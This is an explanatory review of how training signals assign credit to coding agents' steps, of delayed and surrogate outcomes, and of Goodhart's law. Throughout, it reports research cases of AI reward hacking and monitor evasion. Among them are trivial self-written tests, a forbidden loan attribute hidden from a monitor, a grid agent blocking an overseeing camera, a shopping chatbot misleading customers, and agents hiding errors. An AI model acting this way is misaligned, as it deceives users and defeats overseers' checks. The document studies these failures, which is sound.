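Process feedback scores the steps that led to a result, while outcome feedback scores only the result. Process feedback often comes from a process reward model, which is trained to judge intermediate steps. One way to label such a model's training data, introduced in a system called Math-Shepherd, is to sample several continuations from each step of a solution and mark the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

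Continuing a mathematics solution from a given step only requires generating more text, but continuing a coding agent's attempt also requires a copy of the project exactly as it was at that step. With eight continuations at each of 50 steps, labelling a single attempt takes 400 more partial attempts. AgentPRM avoids this by training its step scorer with temporal-difference (TD) learning, and reports needing about an eighth as many samples as labelling by continuation.

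Finer scores outperform outcome feedback in most comparisons. AgentPRM reports a gain of 19 points over a model that scores only outcomes. An earlier version of Zhang's survey, which covered 47 papers, pooled 13 results from six methods of assigning credit within an attempt and compared each with GRPO. The average gain was 8.5 points on tasks where an agent acts in an environment and 6.0 on reasoning problems. This is consistent with a single score working less well on longer tasks, but three of the five results for agents came from the same method.

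The larger weakness is in the original papers' comparisons. Zhang informally checked 41 methods and found none that had been compared with a baseline given the same total computing budget. This matters because step-level scoring usually needs extra computation, and GRPO would also improve if it spent that computation on more attempts.

Each intermediate score also gives the agent another number it can raise without fixing the bug. If step scores are added up, the agent can make up for a bad step by adding harmless ones. An honest solution with three steps that score 0.8 each totals 2.4, while a solution with one bad step at 0.1 and five harmless steps at 0.9 each totals 4.6. PURE, a 2025 method by Cheng and colleagues, values a solution by its worst step, so these two solutions score 0.8 and 0.1. This removes the reward for adding harmless steps, although the agent can still gain by making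 the bad step look good to the scorer.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment uses the outcome of a finished attempt to assign credit to the actions taken in it. If an action becomes more probable when you know the attempt succeeded, it probably contributed to the success. In the original theory, an action's credit is the reward multiplied by the ratio of its probability given the outcome to its probability beforehand. An action that was 20% likely beforehand and is 40% likely in hindsight is credited with twice the reward. *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that estimating the hindsight probability usually takes an extra model or an extra pass through the policy.

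Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the language model's prompt. It then uses an extra pass to measure the probability the model assigns to each action the agent took. The pass takes only about 8.3% of training time because it generates no alternative actions. HCAPO divides each action's hindsight probability by the average for the attempt, so three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. It adds the resulting credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but cancels any negative correction in a successful attempt.

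As a shortcut, HCAPO divides by the attempt's average instead of the action's own earlier probability, which can inflate the ratio for obvious actions. Listing the files may have a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome. The original theory would give it a ratio of 1, but HCAPO would give it 1.5 in this example. HCAPO also mainly shares out credit for successes, so it does little for the failed 50-step repair. If failure scores 0, multiplying by any ratio still gives 0, and the good steps and the bad one remain indistinguishable.

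HCAPO nevertheless did much better than GRPO. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO completed 91.4% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find a product that matches a description, the figures were 73.8% and 66.1%. Agents trained with HCAPO also needed fewer steps on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

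The lead over other step-level methods is small. GiGPO (Feng and colleagues, 2025) groups the steps where several attempts reached the same observation and compares what happened after each. If five attempts all reach the same error message, the action that most often leads to a pass gets the most credit. But a terminal can show the same message in two attempts when only one of them has a damaged configuration file. *SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) separates such cases by checking whether the same action led to different results, then calculates TD errors from the averages of the remaining groups.

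| Method (7-billion-parameter model) | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, as reported by Tan and colleagues | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, as reported by Liu and colleagues | 90.1% | 76.3% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| SHADOW | 97.7% | 81.5% |

The GRPO figures are identical in the two papers, and Tan and colleagues say they copied their baselines from earlier work. The two WebShop figures for GiGPO differ by 3.5 points, and HCAPO scores 1 point above the lower one. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that step-level credit beats whole-attempt credit on these two benchmarks, but it does not show that HCAPO beats GiGPO.

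### Measuring progress towards a known answer

Tao and colleagues developed a method that can credit useful steps in a failed attempt. Their agents answer difficult questions by searching through documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. After each call, the trainers measure the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the known correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. The agent does not see this probability.

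The method, TRACE, defines the gap to the answer as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Each call's reward is the logarithm of the old gap divided by the new one, after adding a small constant to both. Ignoring the constant, if the agent opens a useful page and the gap falls from 4 to 2, that call gets log 2, or about 0.69. A redundant search that leaves the gap at 2 gets 0, and another useful page that lowers it to 1 gets 0.69 again. If the agent then misreads the page and answers wrongly, the whole attempt still gets a negative GRPO advantage, but the two useful calls each get a positive term of their own.

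These rewards cancel like the shaping bonuses, so their total depends only on the first and last gaps, and redundant searches cannot raise it. But TRACE does not set the final value to 0, so it rewards finishing with good evidence as well as answering correctly. In the full method, each call also gets some credit for progress over the next two calls, because a search may only turn up a link that the agent opens later. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that, with this change, the rewards no longer cancel exactly.

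The experiments comparing GRPO with TRACE used models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, with the same data, tools and final reward for every method. Across four search benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 29.5 with GRPO and 34.0 with TRACE, and the larger one averaged 32.5 and 38.1. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the smaller model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. GRPO, which uses only the final reward, therefore achieved about four fifths of TRACE's improvement on that benchmark.

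GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12 points on ALFWorld but did worse than GRPO in the same experiment, averaging 26.5 with the smaller model and 29.7 with the larger one. One likely reason is that GiGPO depends on several attempts reaching the same observation, which happens often in a small simulated house and rarely in an open-ended search. A designer choosing a method for a coding agent therefore cannot rely on how methods rank on household tasks.

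Tao and colleagues also found that too much emphasis on the progress score could lower accuracy. As they increased its weight, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 33.6 to 35.6 and then fell to 31.1. When they gave each call a share of the credit for much later progress, accuracy fell to 28.9, below GRPO. These were single training runs, so the small differences may be chance, but the larger drops suggest that an intermediate score works best as a supplement to the final one.

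*ABSeeker* describes a related method that works backwards from the correct answer to the clues an agent would need, then scores each search by the clues it recovers, even when the attempt fails. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% on the BrowseComp benchmark, compared with 6.7% for the TRACE model of the same size. The two started from different base models, so the difference is weak evidence about which way of assigning credit is better.

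Both methods suit questions with one short answer, but a bug may have many correct patches. If a developer used a reference patch as the answer, the agent would lose credit for moving towards a different fix that worked just as well.

### When the log cannot identify the cause

Hindsight scores, process reward models and value estimates are all based on what happened. Zhang proves that this is sometimes not enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

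Suppose a coding agent clears the build cache in half of its attempts, and every attempt passes. The cache was stale in exactly the attempts where the agent cleared it, but the logs do not record whether it was stale. In one possible case, clearing the cache always works, and leaving it alone works only when it is fresh. Clearing it then raises the average chance of a pass from 50% to 100%. In another, leaving the cache alone always works, and clearing it works only when it is stale, because clearing a fresh cache deletes a file the project needs. Clearing it then lowers the average chance from 100% to 50%. Both cases produce the same logs, so no method that uses only the logs can distinguish them, however many logs there are.

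To estimate how much an action affected the result, a developer can save the complete state of the project before the action, continue from there many times with the action and many times with an alternative, and compare the results. This is possible for software because a program can restore a copy of the files and the running environment. Giving a language model the same conversation again is not enough if the files have changed since then.

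Such experiments take too many resources to run at every step, but many steps may not need them. CARL, another method in Zhang's survey, updates the policy only at the steps where the policy's choice of action was most uncertain. It reportedly needs 72% fewer gradient updates with no loss of performance. A developer could use this measure of uncertainty to choose where to run experiments, although it would miss mistakes an agent makes confidently.

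### Written feedback at the faulty step

Even a perfectly assigned score measures only how good an action was, but written feedback can specify a better one. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company, which makes an AI code editor, used such feedback to train its coding model.

In one of Cursor's examples, an agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets a "Tool not found" error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Cursor instead inserts a short hint listing the available tools into the conversation just before the faulty turn. The model with the hint acts as a teacher, giving the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one.

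The model without the hint is the student. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, by reducing the KL divergence between them. After enough updates, the model should choose the right tool without a hint. Training on the final reward continues at the same time.

A pass or fail carries little information by comparison. If one attempt in five passes, each result carries about 0.72 bits, less than a fair coin flip, and training has to use that one result to judge every step. The teacher supplies a target probability for each token the student could have written at each point in the turn. Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 0.70 and the right one 0.01. A penalty makes the missing tool less likely but does not identify the right one, and a reward can reinforce the right tool only after the student happens to try it, about once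 in a hundred turns. If the hint raises the teacher's probability for the right tool to 0.90, a single example is enough to move the student towards it.

Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but reports no separate measurement of how much it helped. A person or another model has to find the faulty turn and write a useful hint, which is easy for a missing tool and much harder for a poor choice of architecture. A mistaken hint would train the model towards the wrong action just as efficiently. Because the teacher is the same model as the student, a hint can only bring out what the model can already do.

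## Acting on feedback when the real outcome comes later

A training algorithm can assign credit for a result only once it has that result. A coding agent's tests finish in minutes, but its developers may need weeks to learn whether a fix holds up in use. If it doesn't, they revert it, undoing the change to the code. Reverts are closer to the true objective than test results because they reflect what happened to real users.

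### Labels collected too early

Suppose developers eventually revert 20% of an agent's fixes, and half of those reverts happen in the first week. A trainer who labels each fix after one week will count only 10% as bad. The remaining bad fixes go into the training data as successes.

If every kind of fix failed at this pace, the mistake would do little damage, because each measured revert rate would be half its true value and the best kind of fix would still rank first. But if developers revert 20% of one kind of fix, always within a week, and 30% of another kind, with only a quarter of those reverts in the first week, the one-week rates are 20% and 7.5%. Training would then favour the second kind, which is worse but takes longer to fail.

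Waiting makes the labels more accurate. If half the remaining bad fixes fail each week, a four-week window catches 15 out of every 16, and the measured rate rises to 18.75%. But the newest labels then describe a policy that is four weeks old. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the same trade-off in online advertising, where a person may click an advertisement today and buy the product later. The delay can range from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017).

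In 2014 Olivier Chapelle proposed a model for advertising that doesn't need a fixed window. It does not count a click without a purchase as a failure, since the purchase may still come. Applied to fixes, the model estimates two numbers together: the probability *p* that developers will ever revert a fix, and the rate λ at which the bad fixes fail. The probability that a fix is still in place at age *t* is

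$$P(\text{no revert by age } t) = (1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

The first term covers the good fixes, and the second covers the bad ones that haven't failed yet. With the numbers above, 90% of all fixes are still in place after one week (the 80% that are good, plus 10% that are bad), so a fix that has lasted a week has an 11% chance of being bad. After four weeks, the chance is 1.5%. Under this model, a week without failure is therefore weak evidence that a fix is good, and a month is much stronger evidence.

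The trainer fits the model by finding the values of *p* and λ that make the observed reverts and their timing most probable. The timing matters because a one-week revert rate of 10% could mean that 10% of fixes are bad and fail quickly, or that 20% are bad and fail slowly. Reverts would have almost stopped by the end of the week if the bad fixes fail quickly, whereas if they fail slowly, day seven still brings about 55% as many reverts as day one, and more are still to come. The model can also let *p* and λ vary with the kind of fix, to account for kinds that fail late.

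The formula assumes that failures are most frequent at the start and then decline smoothly. Real delays often don't follow that curve, and in advertising they tend to be periodic. A bug in a month-end billing routine causes no complaints for weeks, and the model would wrongly count those weeks as evidence that the fix was sound.

A trainer can also label every fix as good immediately, and add a second copy labelled bad if the fix is later reverted. This keeps the data fresh but distorts the counts. If 20 of 100 fixes are reverted, the data contains 100 good labels and 20 bad ones, so 16.7% of the labels are bad instead of 20%. Dividing the share of bad labels by the share of good ones gives 20% again. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compares this correction with four other approaches, including Chapelle's.

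### What a late result can still teach

A correct label loses some of its value if the policy changes before the label arrives. Suppose the old policy gave a fix a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.02. If the fix is then reverted, the penalty mostly discourages something the agent now rarely does. The usual correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is 0.1 here. If the probabilities had moved the other way, the ratio would be 10, and one late result could dominate a whole batch.

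Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out in general how delay affects regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with making the single best choice every time. Delay multiplies regret when results can change arbitrarily from one round to the next (the adversarial case), but only adds to it when results come from fixed probabilities (the stochastic case).

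Suppose a learner has a regret of √*n* after *n* rounds when results arrive without delay, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. Now suppose each result arrives 99 rounds late. In the adversarial case, one can run 100 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its last result before its next turn. Each copy plays 100 rounds and has a regret of 10, for a total of 1,000, ten times the regret without delay. In the stochastic case with two options, where a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret, acting on old information adds at most about 99, for a total of roughly 200.

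Delay does much less harm when the world stays the same. The number of decisions the agent makes during the delay also matters. A month's wait does little harm if the agent writes 50 fixes in that time, but a great deal if it writes 50,000. These results don't transfer exactly to a coding agent, which changes the software it works on, but they suggest that developers should deploy an agent more slowly when the projects it works on are changing quickly.

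A late result can also influence an agent without changing its parameters. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on replayed real events, with some outcomes settling after each simulated day. In one method, a separate process records the agent's past commitments, what happened, and statistics such as the number of false alarms, and adds these notes to what the agent reads. Another method runs three agents at once and each day accepts only the commitments of the one with the best record so far. A third method, revising the code around the agent at intervals, helped only when a strong model such as GPT-5.6 Sol made the revisions, and it used up the budget.

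### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a result not yet known. For the coding agent, this might be the number of crash reports in the first week. Fixes with fewer crash reports must be reverted less often, and among fixes with the same number of crash reports, the chance that developers will revert a fix must not depend on which policy wrote it. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this second condition in 1989.

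*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains two ways a surrogate can fail. When crash reports are the surrogate for later reverts, a new policy may affect reverts by some route that doesn't pass through crash reports, such as making the code harder to change later. Or a hidden cause may influence both measurements, as when easy bugs lead to few crash reports and few reverts. A policy that lowers crash reports on hard bugs would then reduce reverts by less than past data suggest. In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. The paper's example is a website where short-term engagement rises but fewer users stay in the long run.

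Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining many early measurements into a surrogate index. An analyst uses old data, where the long-term result is known, to train a model that predicts that result from the early measurements. In a new experiment, the analyst compares the model's average prediction for the treated group with that for the control group. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions this method needs. No hidden factor may influence both who gets the treatment and how they do, Prentice's condition must hold, and the early measurements must predict the result in the same way in the old and new data.

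Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California, where they could check it against nine years of employment records. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over all nine years. This is good evidence that an index can forecast the effect of a fixed programme. But nobody had repeatedly adjusted the job training to raise the index, as a training algorithm does.

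*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for recommending podcasts that people will still be listening to over the next 60 days. Waiting 60 days to learn about each show is slow, and first-day listening is a poor guide. The method forecasts the 60-day result from listening so far, revises the forecast as more data come in, and uses it to decide which shows to try next. The forecast for a code fix could change in the same way, from a 20% chance of a revert on the first day to 11% after a week without problems. An early mistake does less harm under this method than under a fixed surrogate, because later data correct the forecast.

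### How training breaks a surrogate

Suppose past data show that developers revert 10% of fixes that get no crash report in their first week, and 60% of the others. Under the current policy, 80% of fixes get no crash report in that week, so the index correctly predicts a revert rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

Training against the index raises the share of quiet fixes to 95% and lowers the predicted revert rate to 12.5%. The prediction may be right if the agent achieved this by fixing more bugs. But a program can also avoid a crash by catching the error and carrying on with bad data. If the additional quiet fixes all work this way, developers will still revert 60% of them once they notice the damage, and the true revert rate will stay at 20%. If the hidden errors do so much damage that developers revert 80% of these fixes, the true rate rises to 23% while the index improves.

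*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) calls the broken assumption the invariance of the surrogate-outcome relationship. Quiet weeks did predict good fixes in the old data, when no policy was rewarded for suppressing crashes. Adding more early measurements, such as checks for corrupted data, makes it harder for a policy to raise the index by suppressing crashes. But the relationship between the index and reverts may change with the next policy, so developers still need some real outcomes from recent fixes.

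### Judging after the consequences

Some outcomes take so long that nobody can collect enough of them to train on. In *Thoughts on reward engineering*, Paul Christiano considers training an agent to handle a time horizon of 40 years, and concludes that the reward has to reflect what the judge expects to happen. The judge's forecast then becomes part of the training signal, and the agent may be able to influence that forecast.

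Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that training a simple shopping assistant on early ratings can reward false claims. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an answer soon after reading it. A customer who wants an 8K television will be pleased to hear that one is in stock, and will rate the answer well before discovering that the television isn't 8K.

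Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation postpones the rating until the outcome has been simulated. A chatbot talks to a customer, who decides whether to buy. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, then simulates the result of the purchase. An evaluator compares two such interactions after seeing their simulated results, and the chatbot trains on the evaluator's preferences in the usual way.

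In the experiments, only the chatbot, not the customer, could see the features of three products. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and simulated the results. Liang and colleagues trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task. They measured true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, they divided the lowest price of a suitable product by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when a $1,000 television was suitable scored 0.67.

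These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot, trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after results simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. The weaker simulator still gave most of the benefit, so the method seems to work without very accurate predictions, at least for questions as simple as whether a television has a certain feature.

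Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with 200 people. Before participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 to the hindsight version. Afterwards, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the hindsight version. Participants were given requirements and chose from prepared questions, so real shoppers might be harder to fool or care less about a missing feature. But the study shows that immediate ratings can fail to reveal a large difference in quality.

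How far ahead the simulation should run depends on how much later consequences matter. Liang and colleagues prove that if you stop after *N* steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards on each step lie between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>. With γ = 0.9, this is about 31% of the largest possible difference after 10 steps, and less than 0.5% after 50. The bound covers only the consequences left out, and not mistakes in the simulation itself.

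Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the chatbot no incentive to lie, because what it tells the customer does not affect them. This is convincing for televisions, since a television's resolution is the same whatever the chatbot says. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because the simulator would have to predict failures from the patch the agent wrote. If the simulator underestimated failures in heavily commented code, training would produce more comments. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for processes with many stages.

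### Judging before the consequences

Showing the judge what happened creates a different problem if the agent can make the outcome look good. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, where an early action earns a high reward only in combination with a later one. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, prevents later rewards from influencing earlier actions and instead has the judge predict the value of each action.

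Instead of using the total reward over the rest of the task, MONA trains each action only on

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, which is often zero in the middle of a task. The second is the approval reward, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the judge.

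One experiment had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model scored each test for whether it was valid and correct, and the reward for the code depended on how many of the tests it passed. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 but the code passes only 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the code passes them all. The test score had a weight of 0.1, so ordinary training gives a total reward of 0.69 for the thorough tests and 1.08 for the trivial ones. MONA uses only the test score to update the test-writing step, so it favours the thorough tests.

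Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA got less of the reward that both methods used, but its code did better on the separate tests. The model could already solve such problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it. They think this affected how it explored, which makes it harder to know how often ordinary training would produce such simple tests and poor code in ordinary use.

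In an interview about this experiment with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Daniel Filan pointed out that MONA would not push the model towards thorough tests if trivial ones got the same score. Lindner agreed that the team had not tried a judge that scored correctness alone. He thinks the judge they used also scored comprehensive tests slightly higher, as a person would. MONA therefore needs a judge that scores the better action at least slightly higher, even if that judge would never identify the purpose of the worse one.

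In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove a characteristic that the lender was not supposed to consider, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. By design, the forbidden characteristic predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the characteristic through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as it could have without that information.

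The third was a small grid game where the agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game after the first box, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box. Agents that looked only one step ahead, guided by approval, did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. A designer whose approval signal is noisy may therefore have to accept a higher risk of cheating to get a useful agent.

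### What MONA gives up

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the judge cannot recognise. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. A human judge would probably have given it a low score, and under MONA that score would have made the agent less likely to play it. A reviewer might also give a low score to an unusual repair that works for reasons nobody yet understands.

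How much performance the agent loses depends on the judge. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reward equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If it equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA finds a policy at least as good as the expert's. These guarantees don't hold for a real judge, but MONA isn't limited to copying what the judge would do.

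It also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. A penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged this, since listing many answers makes the code longer. Longer steps, such as an entire bug repair, leave more room for such tricks, but with shorter steps the judge has to approve more steps and predict further ahead.

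Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for systems whose cheating people could no longer reliably detect.

### Why the two methods disagree

A coding agent might get a good score for a bad repair by writing a convincing explanation of a patch that will corrupt data next month. A judge who reads the explanation today approves the patch, but would reject it after seeing next month's data. RLHS addresses this problem, in which the judge has the right preferences but can't foresee the consequences.

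In the second case, the agent turns off error reporting early in the task, and the following month appears to be free of errors. This time, the judge who waits for the result gives a high score. A judge who looks at the individual step sees the agent turning off error reports for no good reason and gives the step a low score, without having to work out the whole scheme. Because MONA doesn't pass the later reward back, the apparently error-free month doesn't reinforce that step.

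Each method therefore leaves open the problem the other addresses. Filan raised an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI system writing a book one paragraph at a time. A judge who thinks ahead from the first paragraph may expect the book to sell well without realising that it will be propaganda. The judge's approval then rewards a bad long-term plan, even though training optimises only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead the judge about an action's consequences.

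They also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they let a frozen model finish the job and used its result as the approval for the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the forbidden characteristic. RLHS could have the same problem because it also shows the judge a simulated result, although its shopping assistant had no comparable way to tamper with that result. The two papers used different tasks, so comparing their numbers can't show which method is better.

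Whether a judge should see the outcome before scoring a coding agent depends largely on who controls the record of that outcome. If users report failures through a system the agent cannot alter, seeing those reports will probably make the judge's scores more accurate. If the agent writes its own logs, a clean log is weak evidence of success, and the judge should score the agent's steps before looking at the result.

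*AdviSD* (2026) uses hindsight with some of this caution to train a model that advises another AI agent. After each attempt, a reviewer with the final score and check results writes a correction for each piece of advice. A copy of the adviser revises the advice based on the correction, much as Cursor's teacher model does with hints, but is instructed to rely only on facts that were available at the time. This discourages advice that depends on a lucky guess or a hidden answer. It does not solve the problem MONA addresses, because a manipulated result would still influence the correction.

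Designers can also train the judge on past outcomes, then have it score new actions before their results are known. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approval methods, from a judge's own prediction to a replay of the whole task, and expect a method to be less safe the more it depends on what the agent achieved. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the difference between MONA and ordinary training in the grid game and adds several kinds of learned approval, as a first step towards measuring that range.

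A judge trained on reverts would have the same weakness as a surrogate index. If developers rarely reverted fixes that turned off error reporting, because nobody saw the errors, the judge would learn to approve such fixes.

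## Why optimising a signal makes it less accurate

In past data, a quiet week after a fix predicted that the fix was good, but this prediction fails once training rewards quiet weeks. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, in work on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control.

The relationship can break down for several reasons, which Goodhart's law does not specify. Some only make training less useful than the scores suggest, but others can leave the system worse than it was before training.

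### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a reviewer's score for a patch is its true quality plus a random error. The top-scoring patch out of a hundred is probably good, but its error probably also raised its score. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a patch that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. In this model, patches with higher scores are still better on average, so the highest-scoring patch is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to handle, because a designer who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it with Bayes's rule.

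In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, longer patches may have been more thorough in a reward model's training data, but that is poor evidence about a patch of 5,000 lines. The reward model may have fitted a straight line to a curve, or different rules may apply beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it.

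Causal Goodhart occurs when designers act on something that was only correlated with what they wanted. Suppose developers rarely had to revert patches that came with a new test, because careful programmers wrote both good code and new tests. If the developers make the agent attach a test to every patch, they get more tests, but the code is no better than before.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly fictional bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them. A coding agent that edits the tests to earn its reward fits this description, even if it doesn't understand what it is doing.

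### Almost every proxy is hackable

One might hope to avoid all four problems by choosing a simpler reward that never conflicts with the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

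J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under the first and second reward functions. If there are no two policies where one has the higher J₁ and the other has the higher J₂, then switching policies to raise one score can never lower the other.

Suppose a sound repair is worth 1, a sloppy repair that still passes the tests is worth 0.5, and a failed repair is worth 0. The tests score these 1, 1 and 0. They never rank a worse agent above a better one if each agent always does the same thing, but they can if an agent mixes its actions. An agent that always writes sloppy repairs scores 1 on the tests and has a true value of 0.5. An agent that writes sound repairs 75% of the time and fails otherwise averages 0.75 on both measures. The first agent therefore scores higher on the tests even though its repairs are worth less on average.

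Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions according to probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of their proof generalises the example. It mixes the best policy with the worst and finds, for each reward, the mixture that scores the same as a third policy. The sloppy agent matches a mixture with 50% sound repairs on true value and one with 100% on the tests. Any mixture between those shares therefore has a higher true value than the sloppy agent but a lower test score. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy score does not avoid the problem.

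For a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. This result offers little assurance about training, because training changes a policy's action probabilities continuously.

The theorem rules out a simplified reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation, so a designer has to limit the optimisation or the available actions. Skalse and colleagues also recommend checking any policy trained on a learned reward before using it. The theorem does not imply that training will produce gaming, because it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward about which policy is better, however small, even for policies that training would never reach. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which is rarely a danger. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change while learning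 to wash dishes.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To find out when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 generation against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

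They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward, here without a KL penalty. They measured how far each method had moved the policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For the gold score they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

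The starting policy scores 0, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the first curve rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and returns to 0 at *d* = 10, where the optimised policy is no better than the starting one.

These constants only illustrate the shape. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, and the experiment stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The constants for the two methods are also not comparable. With the same constants, the second curve would not peak until *d* was about 8,100, because the logarithm grows so slowly. With *b* = 0.5 instead, it would peak at about 2.7 and return to zero at about 7.4.

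Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

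Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the fall in gold score, because under that account the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart in models this weak, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. The gold scores came from another reward model, so the experiment could not detect answers that both reward models and people overrate.

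Language models have changed a great deal since 2022, but newer tests find similar behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe several:

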